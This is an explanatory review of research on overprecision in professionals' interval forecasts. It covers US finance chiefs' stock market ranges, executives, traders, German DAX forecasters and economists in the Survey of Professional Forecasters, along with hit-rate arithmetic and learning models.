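# Overprecision among professionals: how often the interval forecasts of finance chiefs, managers and financial experts contain the outcome

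## What an interval forecast claims and how it is checked

An interval forecast consists of a low figure, a high figure and a stated probability that the outcome will fall between them. For example, a company might ask a project's manager for one cost that the project has a 10% chance of coming in under and another that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. If the manager answers $91 million and $109 million, the manager has given an 80% interval, because that leaves an 80% chance that the cost will fall between the two figures.

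A single outcome is not enough to mark an interval forecast right or wrong. A final cost of 120 would fall outside the range, but a manager whose 80% intervals are exactly right still misses one time in five. Checking therefore requires a series of forecasts. The hit rate is the share of them that contain the outcome, and a forecaster whose 80% intervals have a hit rate of 80% is calibrated. The series has to be fairly long, because a calibrated manager would score six hits or fewer in ten independent forecasts about one time in eight.

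Overprecision is excessive certainty about one's own forecast. In interval forecasts it appears as ranges too narrow for the probability attached to them, and finance papers often call it miscalibration. Psychologists first found it in the laboratory. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that when people are asked for 90% intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile, the intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. People who forecast as part of their job can do as badly. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) found that the 80% intervals US finance chiefs gave for the stock market contained the actual return only about 36% of the time.

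### Overprecision, optimism and believing oneself better than others

"Overconfidence" covers several errors that need not occur together. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. If she thinks she came first when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. She is overprecise if she is too sure of her estimate, whatever that estimate is. Moore and Healy show that the first two errors can run in opposite directions, since on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others.

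In the finance literature, optimism refers to where a forecast is centred. A manager who expects a project to cost 100 when it will cost 115 on average is optimistic, however wide the range around the 100. A colleague who expects 130, and is 80% sure the cost will fall between 127 and 133, is pessimistic and very probably also overprecise.

Many psychology experiments cannot separate these errors. A typical question asks whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how sure the person is of the answer. Someone who is too sure has overrated both their performance and the precision of their knowledge. Interval questions can separate the two errors because the centre and the width of an interval are different numbers. In the survey by Ben-David and colleagues, finance chiefs gave an expected market return and two other figures, a low one with "a 1-in-10 chance" that the return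 would fall below it and a high one with the same chance that the return would exceed it. The researchers could therefore measure optimism and overprecision from the same reply.

### From width to hit rate

If outcomes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the interval has the right centre, the width alone determines the hit rate. Eighty per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its mean, the standard deviation being the usual measure of spread. An interval half as wide as it should be reaches only 0.64 standard deviations to either side, and about 48% of outcomes fall inside it. The same arithmetic gives the other figures here:

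| Width, as a share of the correct width | Hit rate of an "80%" interval | Hit rate of a "90%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 80% | 90% |
| Three quarters | 66% | 78% |
| Half | 48% | 59% |
| One third | 33% | 42% |
| One quarter | 25% | 32% |

Suppose the costs of projects like the manager's have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The correct 80% interval then runs from about 74 to 126. The manager's range of 91 to 109 is roughly a third as wide and would contain the cost about 35% of the time.

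Researchers can also turn a range into a standard deviation, the forecaster's imputed volatility, and compare it with some outside measure of how much the quantity varies. Ben-David and colleagues use this formula:

imputed volatility = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) / 2.65

For the manager this is (109 − 91) / 2.65, or about 6.8. In a normal distribution those two percentiles are exactly 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the formula gives a figure about 3% too small, which hardly matters when the ranges are too narrow by a factor of two or three. The divisor comes from work on estimating a whole distribution from a few of its points. Keefer and Bodily (1983) found surprisingly large differences in accuracy among the shortcuts then in use for this. The divisor also suits the stock market, where Ben-David and colleagues estimated a distance of 2.64 from returns between 1950 and 2000.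 A ten-year average varies less than a single year does, so when the forecast is of a ten-year average, the researchers multiply the result by the square root of ten to get a yearly figure.

Unlike the hit rate, imputed volatility can be checked without waiting for the outcome. On the day of the forecast, a researcher can compare it with past volatility or with the VIX, an index of the stock market volatility that option prices imply. But imputing volatility requires an assumption about the shape of the forecaster's beliefs, and the two bounds give very little information about that shape.

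### Two limits of the hit rate

A low hit rate can come from ranges that are too narrow or from ranges centred in the wrong place. An 80% interval of the right width hits only about 60% of the time if its centre is off by one standard deviation, and so does a well-centred interval about two thirds as wide as it should be. The side on which the misses fall helps distinguish the two causes. If forecasters are consistently optimistic about costs, most misses fall above the range, whereas ranges that are well centred but too narrow miss on both sides.

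But a misplaced centre is only a partial excuse, because a forecaster who might have the centre wrong ought to know that and widen the range to allow for it. Suppose the cost varies with a standard deviation of 20, and the manager's estimate of the mean has its own standard deviation of 15. The variances of independent errors add, so the combined standard deviation is the square root of 20² + 15², which is 25. A manager who allows only for the 20 will have a hit rate of about 69%.

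In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments in which they asked people for the distribution of everyday quantities, such as the daily commute of a full-time worker picked at random in Philadelphia. The distributions people gave were about as spread out as the real ones, which is too narrow for anyone who does not know where the real distribution lies. Participants knew they were uncertain about this but did not know how to reflect it in their answers. A range as wide as the historical record is therefore a lenient standard for professionals, since it is wide enough only for a forecaster who has no doubt about the average.

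The other limit is that a large number of forecasts may provide little independent evidence. Ben-David and colleagues collected 13,346 one-year forecasts of the US stock market in 40 quarterly surveys, and everyone who answered in a given quarter was forecasting the same number. If the market then falls by a third, nearly all of them miss together. Forecasts from neighbouring quarters also overlap, since the year that starts in March shares nine months with the year that starts in June. If all 13,346 forecasts were independent, the standard error of the hit rate (the usual margin of sampling error) would be about 0.4 percentage points. After correcting for the overlap, the researchers put it at 7.8 points, roughly what 38 independent forecasts would give. The gap between 36% and 80% is still more than five times that, so the finding of overprecision stands. Comparisons between one quarter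 and another are much less reliable than the number of forecasts suggests.

### Why width matters to an investment decision

The width of a forecast interval matters when a company has to prepare for bad outcomes or could change its plans after learning more. It doesn't affect the simplest investment decisions. A company that accepts any project whose average return exceeds its cost of capital needs only the forecast of that average, so a manager who gets the average right but makes the range far too narrow will pick the same projects as a well-calibrated manager.

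For example, a company may want a reserve that a project's cost will exceed only 1 time in 10. The expected cost is 100 and the true standard deviation is 20, but the manager believes the standard deviation is 7. The manager would therefore set aside 100 + 1.28 × 7, or about 109. With the true standard deviation, 109 is only 0.45 standard deviations above the mean, and the cost exceeds it about 1 time in 3. The company would need a reserve of about 126 to meet its target. The average shortfall per project increases by an even larger factor, from the roughly 0.3 that the manager expects to about 4.3, counting projects that stay within the reserve as zero.

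The same applies to borrowing. If a firm expects to have 100 in cash next year and owes 85, its chance of falling short is less than 2% with a standard deviation of 7, but about 23% with a standard deviation of 20. A finance chief who believes the standard deviation is 7 will see room for more debt.

A range that is too narrow also makes waiting look pointless. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and will be worth 105 on average, so building now gains 5 on average. In a year the firm will learn whether the true value is above or below that average, with equal odds, but the delay costs 3 either way. If the value can differ from the average by only 7, a firm that waits will build only in the good case and gain 12 half the time. That averages 6, or 3 after the cost of the delay, so the firm should build now. If the value can differ by 20, waiting gains 12.5 on average, or 9.5 after the delay,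 so the firm should wait. A manager who expects a difference of 7 when it is really 20 will therefore build too early, even though the estimate of 105 is correct.

J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker described a real plant of this sort in *Managing Overconfidence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1992). A leading US manufacturer asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales, got 23 to 35 units a day, and designed a highly automated factory to take advantage of that narrow range. A worldwide recession then pushed sales well below 23, and the factory ran far under its break-even point and made enormous losses. This is a single case, chosen because it went wrong, and a careful forecaster might have missed the recession too. Still, a range with a lower bottom would have given the company a reason to pay for a more flexible plant.

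### The first tests on managers

The laboratory evidence had a weakness as a guide to business. Its subjects were mostly undergraduates, who were asked about things they had little reason to know, such as how long an Asian elephant is pregnant. People who know their field may also know the limits of their knowledge. To test this, Russo and Schoemaker gave more than two thousand executives questionnaires about their own industries.

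The executives did about as badly as the students. *Are you dangerously overconfident?* (2011) quotes a New Yorker passage in which David Brooks gives two of the results. Advertising managers were 90% confident but wrong 61% of the time, and people in the computer industry were 95% confident but wrong 80% of the time, so their hit rates were 39% and 20%. The computer figure seems to be extreme. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that the same tests, which also covered petroleum and money management, typically produced hit rates of 40% to 60% for 90% and 95% intervals. If forecast errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval with a hit rate in that range is between a third and a half as wide as it would need to be to contain 90% of outcomes.

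These questions were about the executives' industries, though, and a money manager can know the business well without ever having to estimate the particular figures in the questionnaire at work. Professional auditors did much better on a task closer to their own work. In a 1982 study that McKenzie and colleagues describe, auditors gave ranges for account balances in financial statements, and their 98% intervals contained the correct balance 93% of the time. Their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. But the experimenters had trained the auditors in detail on subjective probability and let them revise their answers, so the training may explain the result better than their auditing experience does.

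McKenzie and colleagues compared experts with novices, which Russo and Schoemaker had not done. They asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% intervals on 20 questions about the technology industry and 20 about the university, so each group was expert in one topic and novice in the other. Participants were told to expect about four misses in the 40 questions. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The midpoints of the experts' intervals were closer to the correct answers, but the intervals were also narrower, so they contained the correct answer about as often as the novices' intervals did.

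Someone buying a house might still prefer the expert's range. An estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 is more useful than one of $200,000 to $800,000, even if the house then sells for $525,000 and only the wide range contains the price. But people seem inclined to trust the narrow range's stated probability, which is dangerous. When McKenzie and colleagues asked experts and novices what others would expect of an expert, both groups correctly predicted narrower and better-centred ranges, but they also wrongly predicted that experts would be much less overconfident.

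## Chief financial officers forecasting the stock market, 2001 to 2018

In Duke University's quarterly survey, financial officers forecast the return on the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. They have reason to follow the index at work, because investors routinely compare a company's shares with it. All respondents forecast the same public number, so their replies are easy to compare and inside knowledge is little help.

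Ben-David and colleagues used the 40 surveys from June 2001 to March 2011. Most respondents were chief financial officers (CFOs) of mid-size and large US companies. In each of the 13,346 replies, the respondent completed the line "Over the next year, I expect the annual S&P 500 return will be:" with an expected return and the two ends of an 80% interval.

The average reply ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 points, with an expected return of 5.8%. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of one-year returns ran from −13.4% to 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the CFOs gave a wider range. The ranges in 58% of the replies implied a volatility below that of the market's calmest year in six decades.

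Ranges about a third as wide as the historical one should contain the outcome about a third of the time, and they did:

| Surveys | Return below the range | Return inside the range | Return above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 quarters | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm period, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Quarters with below-median VIX | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
| Quarters with above-median VIX | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

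Over the whole decade, outcomes fell above and below the CFOs' ranges almost equally often, which suggests that the ranges were too narrow rather than misplaced. In the calm period, nearly all the misses were above the range because the market did better than the CFOs expected.

The CFOs widened their ranges when the market was more volatile, but by far too little. When the VIX was 9.4 points (one standard deviation) higher, their average range was 2.2 points wider, almost entirely because they lowered the bottom of it. Their hit rate was lowest when the VIX was high.

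Across the 40 surveys, the researchers found no relation between the return CFOs expected and the return that followed. The CFOs therefore showed no ability to predict the market that would justify a range narrower than the historical one.

The CFOs' ranges were closer to the historical record over ten years than over one. Their average range for the ten-year average return was 9.4 percentage points wide, against 12.4 in the record, and 18.0% of them gave a range wider than the record. None of these forecasts had come due by the end of the study, so their hit rate is not yet known. The ten-year ranges were also wider than the one-year ranges imply. If yearly returns are independent, a CFO who gives a 14.5-point range for one year should give a range of only about 4.6 points for a ten-year average. The CFOs may have given wider ranges because they allowed for being wrong about the long-run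 average itself. In quarters when they disagreed more about the ten-year return than about the one-year return, their ten-year ranges were also relatively wide.

### Numeracy, non-response and the financial crisis

Some CFOs might give narrow ranges because they are bad at estimating, rather than because they are especially sure. To test this, the researchers asked CFOs in the March 2011 survey how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year, and asked them not to use a calculator. The answer is 20, and 54% of the CFOs came within a year of it. Those who made larger errors did not give noticeably narrower market ranges. However, the question mainly tests arithmetic, and a CFO could answer it correctly but still have a poor sense of what a 1-in-10 chance means.

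Non-response is a more serious worry, because only 5% to 8% of recipients usually answered the survey. Suppose 7% answered and had a hit rate of 36%. The whole group would still be calibrated if the other 93% had a hit rate of about 83%.

The researchers therefore used company characteristics to predict which firms would have overprecise CFOs, and found no sign that those firms were more likely to be in the sample. Large companies were more common in the sample than in the economy, but their CFOs did slightly better, with a hit rate of 38.0% at companies with sales above $500 million and 34.2% at smaller ones. These checks could miss a difference between CFOs at similar companies, but that difference would have to be enormous for CFOs as a group to be well calibrated.

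CFOs' ranges missed the stock market's return most of the time even before the 2008 crash, which made their record worse. The first draft of *Managerial Overconfidence and Corporate Policies*, written by Ben-David, Harvey and Graham in December 2007, found that 38% of nearly 7,000 forecasts over six years contained the actual return. The 2010 revision, which included the crash and covered 11,681 forecasts, put the figure at 33%. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the 280 CFOs in the first survey of 2008 gave a range that contained the next year's return, which was −47.2%.

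The decade also contained few separate market outcomes, so the standard error of the hit rate is large, at 7.8 points. Even if each year counts as only one outcome, for a total of ten, a calibrated forecaster would get four hits or fewer less than 1% of the time. The comparison with the historical range uses six decades of returns, so it doesn't depend on what happened after 2001.

### Japan and the years after 2011

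Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki repeated many of the tests in Japan for *Managerial Overconfidence* (2012), using 50 years of New Year's Day surveys of chief executives by the newspaper Nihon Keizai. Ben-David and colleagues quote a hit rate of 36.3% from this work for one-year forecasts between 2000 and 2011, the same as the American figure. Only 1.0% of the executives gave a range wider than the 58.8 points that the Japanese market's past volatility implied. Inoue and colleagues still judged Japanese chief executives less miscalibrated than their American counterparts, a judgement that may rest on the earlier decades.

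Boutros and colleagues added 24 more of the American surveys, from the third quarter of 2011 to the third quarter of 2017, with the last outcomes in 2018. The hit rate fell to 24.0%, even though there was no crash in this period. Large gains can be outside a narrow range as easily as large losses. In 2013, for instance, the index rose by about 30%, well above the average upper bound of 11.8% in the earlier surveys.

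Over the two periods together, the researchers put the hit rate at 31.5%. A direct count of the 14,800 forecasts that they could trace to a particular person gives 29%. The ranges were centred correctly on average, with both the expected and the actual return at 5.0%. But they implied a standard deviation of 5.5%, and the actual figure was 17.1%. The ranges were therefore about 32% of the correct width. A well-centred 80% interval that narrow contains the outcome about 32% of the time, so the narrowness is enough to explain almost the entire shortfall from 80%.

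### What finance chiefs learn from a miss

CFOs who forecast the market find out a year later whether their range was wide enough, yet those who gave narrow ranges usually kept giving them. Ben-David and colleagues found that a CFO whose imputed volatility was below the VIX in one survey had a 98.3% chance of being below it again in a survey at least a year later.

Boutros and colleagues studied how CFOs responded to feedback in 4,643 cases in which the same person gave a range, saw the outcome and then gave a new range four quarters after the first. After a miss, when the outcome fell outside the range, the new range was about 2.0 points wider than the old one, which had averaged 12.3 points. A range based on historical returns would have been about 41 points wide. After a hit, the new range was about 5.6 points narrower. Because 72% of the forecasts missed, the two changes nearly cancelled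 out, and the average width changed little from year to year.

When the market's return landed above or below their range, CFOs widened their later ranges mainly on that side of the central forecast.

CFOs whose first range missed the outcome widened their next one by about 3.0 points, but this effect had disappeared by the ninth forecast. Those who began with ranges under 10 points, and so most needed to widen them, added only 0.3 points after a miss, while those who began above 20 points added 7.4. The most frequent respondent made 44 forecasts, starting with a range of 5 points. The running average of this CFO's ranges rose to 13 points over the next 17 forecasts and was still about 13 at the end.

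### A Bayesian explanation

Boutros and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for combining an existing belief with new evidence. In its simplest version, the forecaster knows the average return but is unsure of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The model uses a gamma distribution for beliefs about the inverse of the variance, and the updating rule then simplifies to:

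new variance = (n × old variance + surprise²) / (n + 1)

The surprise is the difference between the actual return and the average return. The forecaster holds the old belief as firmly as if it were based on n past returns.

A CFO's range of 12.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6. If the return then differs from the expected one by 20 points, the next range will be about 19.8 points wide if n is 10 and about 14.3 points wide if n is 50. The second result is close to the 2-point increase in the data. Each new return also raises n by one, so later surprises have less effect, as they did among the CFOs. The researchers also argue that people who believe the variance is low tend to hold that belief firmly, which would explain why the CFOs with the narrowest ranges changed them least.

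They do not suggest that CFOs actually do this calculation, and the model does not explain the original belief. Anyone who had studied fifty years of returns would have found a standard deviation of around 17, not 4.6. A Bayesian forecaster should also become calibrated eventually, but even the CFOs with the longest records showed no sign of doing so.

The narrowing after a hit is even harder to fit. With n at 50, one hit can narrow the range by about 1% at most, far less than the 5.6 points in the data. Much of that change may be chance. If a CFO's answers vary a little at random from survey to survey, an unusually narrow range is more likely to miss, and the next range will probably be wider even if the CFO has learned nothing. When the researchers controlled for this, ranges were still 1.2 points wider after a miss than after a hit. That is evidence of some learning, but much less than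 the original difference of about 7.5 points suggests.

CFOs are less confident in their more extreme forecasts. Sonsino and Roth studied a large panel of CFO forecasts and ran four experiments for *The decrease in confidence with forecast extremity* (2025). They found that ranges widened as the central forecast moved away from zero in either direction, so a CFO who expects a 15% gain tends to give a wider range than one who expects 3%. Some of the extra width comes from hedging, as when a forecaster who expects a big rise leaves more room for a fall, but the pattern survived when the researchers made the intervals symmetrical. The extra doubt should make CFOs slower to act on very optimistic forecasts. It only partly corrects their overprecision, since the volatility that optimistic CFOs expected was still less than half the VIX.

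### Own projects, investment and debt

Overprecision about the stock market matters more because CFOs also seem overprecise about their own companies. In the second quarter of 2007, Ben-David and colleagues asked each CFO for the same three figures for the internal rate of return (the yearly return on the money invested) on investments the company would make that year. The ranges implied an average standard deviation of 5.3%, compared with the 36.5% the researchers cite for the return on capital at US public companies and 47.4% for individual share prices.

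These benchmarks probably exaggerate the problem, because a company's share price or profits in a single year can swing much more than the lifetime return on a set of investments. The researchers never saw how the investments turned out, so they could not calculate a hit rate.

Among 331 CFOs, those whose stock market ranges were one standard deviation narrower also gave ranges for their own projects that were about 0.4 standard deviations narrower. This could reflect a general tendency to underestimate risk, though it could partly be a habit of giving narrow ranges in surveys. Later surveys of CFOs in *Presidential Address* (Graham, 2022) also found that companies rely on miscalibrated internal forecasts, which they consider reliable only two years ahead.

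Ben-David and colleagues compared the CFO's ranges with the company's accounts for about 2,500 replies from public companies. They adjusted for optimism and for company characteristics such as size, profitability and industry. Investment averaged 8.7% of the company's assets and was 0.6 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of overprecision in the ten-year forecasts. Debt averaged 22.5% of assets and was 1.3 points higher for each standard deviation of overprecision in the one-year forecasts.

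Both results would be expected if managers saw too little risk in building early or borrowing heavily. But they depend on which forecast is used, because one-year ranges had no clear relation to investment and ten-year ranges had no clear relation to debt. The theory does not obviously explain this difference, so the evidence is weaker than two separate confirmations would be.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. An overprecise CFO may push a company to invest more, but a company that already invests heavily may prefer to hire such a person, or its expansion may make the CFO more confident. The researchers compared each company's average investment in the two years after a CFO took office with the average in the two years before. Investment rose by an extra 0.7 points for each standard deviation of the new CFO's ten-year overprecision. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists,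 the researchers wrote that debt rose too, but the estimates in their paper are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A before-and-after comparison removes lasting differences between companies, but companies do not choose their CFOs at random. A board that has already decided to expand may look for a bold finance chief, and investment would then rise whoever got the job. Ben-David and colleagues could not rule this out, so they do not claim that overprecision caused the extra investment. Inoue and colleagues found that corporate investment in Japan did not seem to increase with miscalibration, which is another reason for caution.

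## Traders, bankers, analysts and economists

Traders and investment bankers judge prices and risks all day, whereas forecasting the stock market is a small part of a finance chief's job. *Overconfidence of professionals and lay men* (Glaser, Langer and Weber, 2005) compared 123 professionals from international banks with a control group of students. The professionals were significantly more overconfident than the students in most tasks. According to LeCompte's *Expert Overconfidence?*, 33 of the professionals were traders and 90 were investment bankers, and the students were specialising in finance and banking.

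In one task, 33 traders and 62 students gave 90% intervals for 20 quantities. Ten were general knowledge, such as the length of the Orinoco river, and ten came from business and finance, such as the number of cars BMW sold worldwide in March 2001. The intervals contained the right answer 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for business and finance. These rates pool the two groups, so they do not show how much traders and students differed. Like Russo and Schoemaker's questionnaires, the task also differs from the participants' daily work.

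Price forecasts are closer to that work, and those ranges were also too narrow on average. But LeCompte notes that some participants strongly underestimated the volatility of shares while others overestimated it.

### Narrow ranges and random error

A low hit rate can result from random errors in setting intervals, even if people are not too sure of themselves on average. Suppose traders are asked for 90% intervals and, through random error, make half of them half the correct width and the rest one and a half times the correct width. The narrow intervals contain about 59% of outcomes and the wide ones about 99%. The overall hit rate is then 79%, although the average width is correct.

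Glaser, Langer and Weber (2013), in *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, measured how much probability each interval actually covers. If a trader gives a 90% interval for a price that follows a known random process, a researcher can calculate the chance that the price will end up inside it. If that chance is 50%, the interval is too narrow, even if the price lands inside it.

Once every range has a figure, the two explanations lead to different predictions. Random errors in width would leave about half of a person's ranges covering more than 90%, whereas overprecision would leave most of them covering less. Random errors should also cancel out over many questions, so a person who gave narrow ranges once would be no more likely than anyone else to do so again. Glaser and colleagues found stable differences between people, among both professionals and students, and concluded that limited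 knowledge plus random error could not explain the results.

A consistent habit of giving narrow ranges does not necessarily reflect consistent certainty. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, varied the confidence level they requested and found that this made no difference to how confident people felt about their ranges. Someone who gives a narrow "90%" interval may think it has a 60% chance of being right. That person is less overconfident than the hit rate suggests, but a colleague who takes the 90% at face value will be just as misled.

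### Ranges and probabilities from the same chart

Glaser, Langer and Weber also tested whether people who are too sure in one kind of forecast are too sure in another. For *On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders* (2007), they recruited a group of students as well as professionals from the trading room of a large bank. Everyone saw artificial share price charts, each generated by a process with either an upward or a downward trend. Participants estimated the probability of each trend and gave a range for the future price.

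Bayes' rule gives the correct probability for a chart of this kind. Suppose the two trends are initially equally likely, and the price rises in 60% of months under the upward trend and in 40% under the downward one. After seven rises and three falls, the odds of an upward trend are (0.6 / 0.4)⁷⁻³, or about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. After 14 rises and six falls, they are about 26 to 1, or 96%. A trader who answers 70% for both charts is underconfident, and more so on the longer one.

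The participants were underconfident when telling the two price processes apart. In the working-paper version, Glaser, Langer and Weber (2003) report that this underconfidence grew when the price history was longer and when the processes were easier to distinguish. But the same people, looking at the same charts, gave ranges for the future price that were too narrow.

This is hard to explain by a single bias that makes traders too sure of everything. Traders may bet too little if they underrate the evidence for a trend, and too much if they underrate how far the price can stray from it. Economists who model "overconfident" traders have to decide which of these judgements they are modelling.

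The participants whose ranges were narrowest for the task also tended to be the least underconfident in their probabilities. A personal tendency towards certainty may therefore affect both answers, even though the type of question determines whether the average answer is overconfident or underconfident. The tendency does not extend to everything called overconfidence. In their 2005 study, Glaser and colleagues found that correlations between distinct tasks were sometimes insignificant or even negative.

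### Twenty years of German stock market forecasts

Each month the ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, surveys financial professionals, most of whom work for German banks, insurers and large companies. Since February 2003 it has asked them for a central forecast and a 90% interval for the DAX, the main German share index, six months ahead.

Deaves, Lüders and Schröder analysed the first two years in *The Dynamics of Overconfidence* (2005). The forecasters had worked in financial markets for 15 years on average, but their ranges were much narrower than the index's record over the previous ten years implied. Two years contain only four separate six-month periods, too few for a useful hit rate, so the researchers converted each six-month range into a one-month range. They divided the distance from the forecast to each bound by √6, or about 2.4, because the standard deviation of returns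 grows with the square root of the length of the period if monthly returns are independent. In the best months about 80% of the converted ranges contained the outcome, and in many months fewer than half did.

The researchers expected success to make forecasters more confident, and forecasters did narrow their next range after a hit, by about 4% of the group's average width. After a miss, they widened it by about 5%. The hits did not justify the narrowing, because in any given month the forecasters who scored a hit had a hit rate of only 31% to 65% in the months before it.

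Experience did not help either. Three more years in financial markets went with a hit rate about 1.2 percentage points lower. The veterans were not noticeably more certain than their juniors, but their central forecasts were worse, which Deaves and colleagues thought might be because people put in less effort as they get older. The result therefore supports the idea that success breeds confidence less strongly than it first appears to.

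The evidence on hits and misses has weaknesses too. The forecasters never gave one-month ranges, so they may not have known whether they had hit or missed. Hits and misses explained less than 1% of the variation in how they changed their ranges. As with the CFOs, some of the apparent learning may be random variation.

Merkle and Schreiber (2024) returned to the survey in *Learning to be overprecise*, with 20 years of data and more than 40,000 forecasts. In a talk about the study, Merkle (2024) criticised the conversion to one-month ranges and put the average hit rate at 42%. A well-centred 90% interval with that hit rate is about a third of the correct width, about as narrow as the American CFOs' ranges. The group was overprecise throughout the 20 years and showed no sign of improving.

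*Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance* (2019) reports that the panel's weak forecasters tend to make extreme forecasts and to give ranges that are less likely to contain the outcome. Leaving out people with poor recent records made the survey somewhat better at predicting the market.

### Skill, luck and the size of the correction

Merkle and Schreiber confirmed that forecasters narrow their ranges after a hit and widen them after a miss. Both changes are in the right direction, but their roughly equal size is enough to prevent calibration.

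Suppose a forecaster narrows the range by one step after every hit and widens it by one step after every miss. The range shrinks while hits outnumber misses and grows while misses outnumber hits, so it settles where about half the outcomes fall inside. To keep a 90% hit rate, the forecaster would have to widen the range nine times as much after a miss as they narrow it after a hit. Merkle describes the participants as "bouncing around 50%" without ever reaching 90%.

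A forecaster who followed Bayes' rule, as in the model that Boutros and colleagues proposed for the CFOs, would react more strongly to misses than to hits. Someone who believes in a 90% interval expects a hit and learns little from one, but a miss should surprise them. Merkle and Schreiber think the data fit self-attribution better. People with this tendency credit successes to their own skill and blame failures on bad luck, so they give too much weight to hits and too little to misses.

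The two accounts also differ on which misses should matter. A Bayesian would take a market rise above the range as seriously as a fall below it, and would usually widen the range even after a narrow miss. A forecaster protecting their self-image may treat a narrow miss as almost right. They may also learn little from a miss on the upside, because it comes when the market is booming and people feel skilled. Merkle and Schreiber could not confirm the Bayesian model's other predictions.

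Deaves and colleagues had also found equal reactions, but they counted them as evidence against self-attribution. They reasoned that people who make excuses for their misses should react less to a miss than to a hit. This reasoning assumes that hits and misses are equally informative, which is not true for a 90% interval, so Merkle and Schreiber's argument is stronger.

Still, the equal reactions are stronger evidence against the Bayesian model than for self-attribution. A forecaster who adjusted the range out of habit, without thinking about skill or luck, could produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask forecasters how they explain their hits and misses.

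### Forecasts without a range

Company analysts, whom Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024) study in *Overprecise forecasts*, usually publish a single figure for a company's earnings instead of an interval, so researchers can't test for overprecision by counting how often the interval contains the outcome. One alternative is to measure how much forecasters revise their forecasts when they learn something new, as economists have done with forecasts of growth and inflation.

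Suppose an economist expects growth of 2% and then receives private information that points to 4%. If the old forecast and the new information are equally reliable, the best new forecast is halfway between them, at 3%. If the economist wrongly believes that the information has only a quarter of the old forecast's error variance, he or she will give it a weight of 0.8 and forecast 3.6%. Growth will then be 0.6 percentage points lower than forecast on average. More generally, growth will tend to fall short of the forecast after an upward revision and exceed it after a downward one.

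Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professional forecasters revise their forecasts too much. Standard models of rational forecasters with imperfect information cannot explain this, but overconfidence in one's own information can. Forecasters might also exaggerate strategically to stand out. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, separated the effect of public news from the rest of each revision and, as their title indicates, favour overconfidence as the explanation.

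### Economists forecasting growth and inflation

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is the best-known source of such forecasts. It also measures how sure economists are by having them divide 100% among a list of ranges for growth or inflation. In May 2024, for example, they gave an average probability of 40% to core inflation being between 2.5% and 2.9% that year.

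In *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Campbell and Moore examined 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. The economists who made them had 53% confidence on average but were correct only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two thirds of the time. A summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal (2024) adds that there was little evidence of optimism, so rosy forecasts do not explain the gap between confidence and accuracy.

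Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reached a milder conclusion from the same survey in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024). Using forecasts from 1982 to 2022, he estimated the variance that each economist's answers implied and calculated this ratio:

ratio = (actual outcome − forecast)² / stated variance

The ratio should average one. If it averages four, the errors are typically twice as large as the economists expect, and their ranges are about half as wide as they should be.

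For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was between two and four for both growth and inflation. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it was below one, which means the economists were slightly better at forecasting than they thought. The margins of error are wide, so the overconfidence is statistically clear only beyond six quarters for growth and at no horizon for inflation.

The two studies disagree partly because they score forecasts differently. Campbell and Moore record only whether a forecast was correct, so a near miss counts the same as a large one, whereas Del Negro's ratio depends on the size of the error. Campbell and Moore's headline figures also average over all forecasts, while Del Negro separates short-term forecasts from long-term ones.

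These differences do not seem to explain the whole gap. If the economists centred their 53% range on their best guess, and their beliefs and errors both followed a normal distribution, their errors would be about 2.5 times as large as they expected. This is because a 53% range reaches 0.72 standard deviations to either side of the centre and a 23% range reaches 0.29. Del Negro's ratio would then be about six. The calculation is rough, but six is higher than his estimate for any horizon, so no mixture of his near and distant forecasts would produce it. Some of the remaining gap may come from the method of turning answers into a variance, which Del Negro found makes a big difference, especially at long horizons.

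A more basic problem is that the economists' answers depend on the ranges in the questionnaire. In 2014 the survey halved the width of its ranges for one measure of inflation, from 1 percentage point to half a point. Economists who had been using four ranges on average should have needed about eight to express the same beliefs, but they used five. Their answers covered about 2.5 points of inflation instead of 4, so they looked much more certain. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, argue that true uncertainty had hardly changed. The same economists' answers stayed fairly stable for two other inflation measures, whose ranges the survey had not changed.

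Knüppel and Pavlova warn that findings of overconfidence or underconfidence from this survey may therefore be spurious. The questionnaire might explain some of Del Negro's pattern, because it offers the same ranges for this year as for next year. Economists who spread their answers over four or five ranges for both years will look too cautious about this year and too sure about next year. The questionnaire is a less plausible explanation for why a third of the forecasts made with 100% confidence were wrong.

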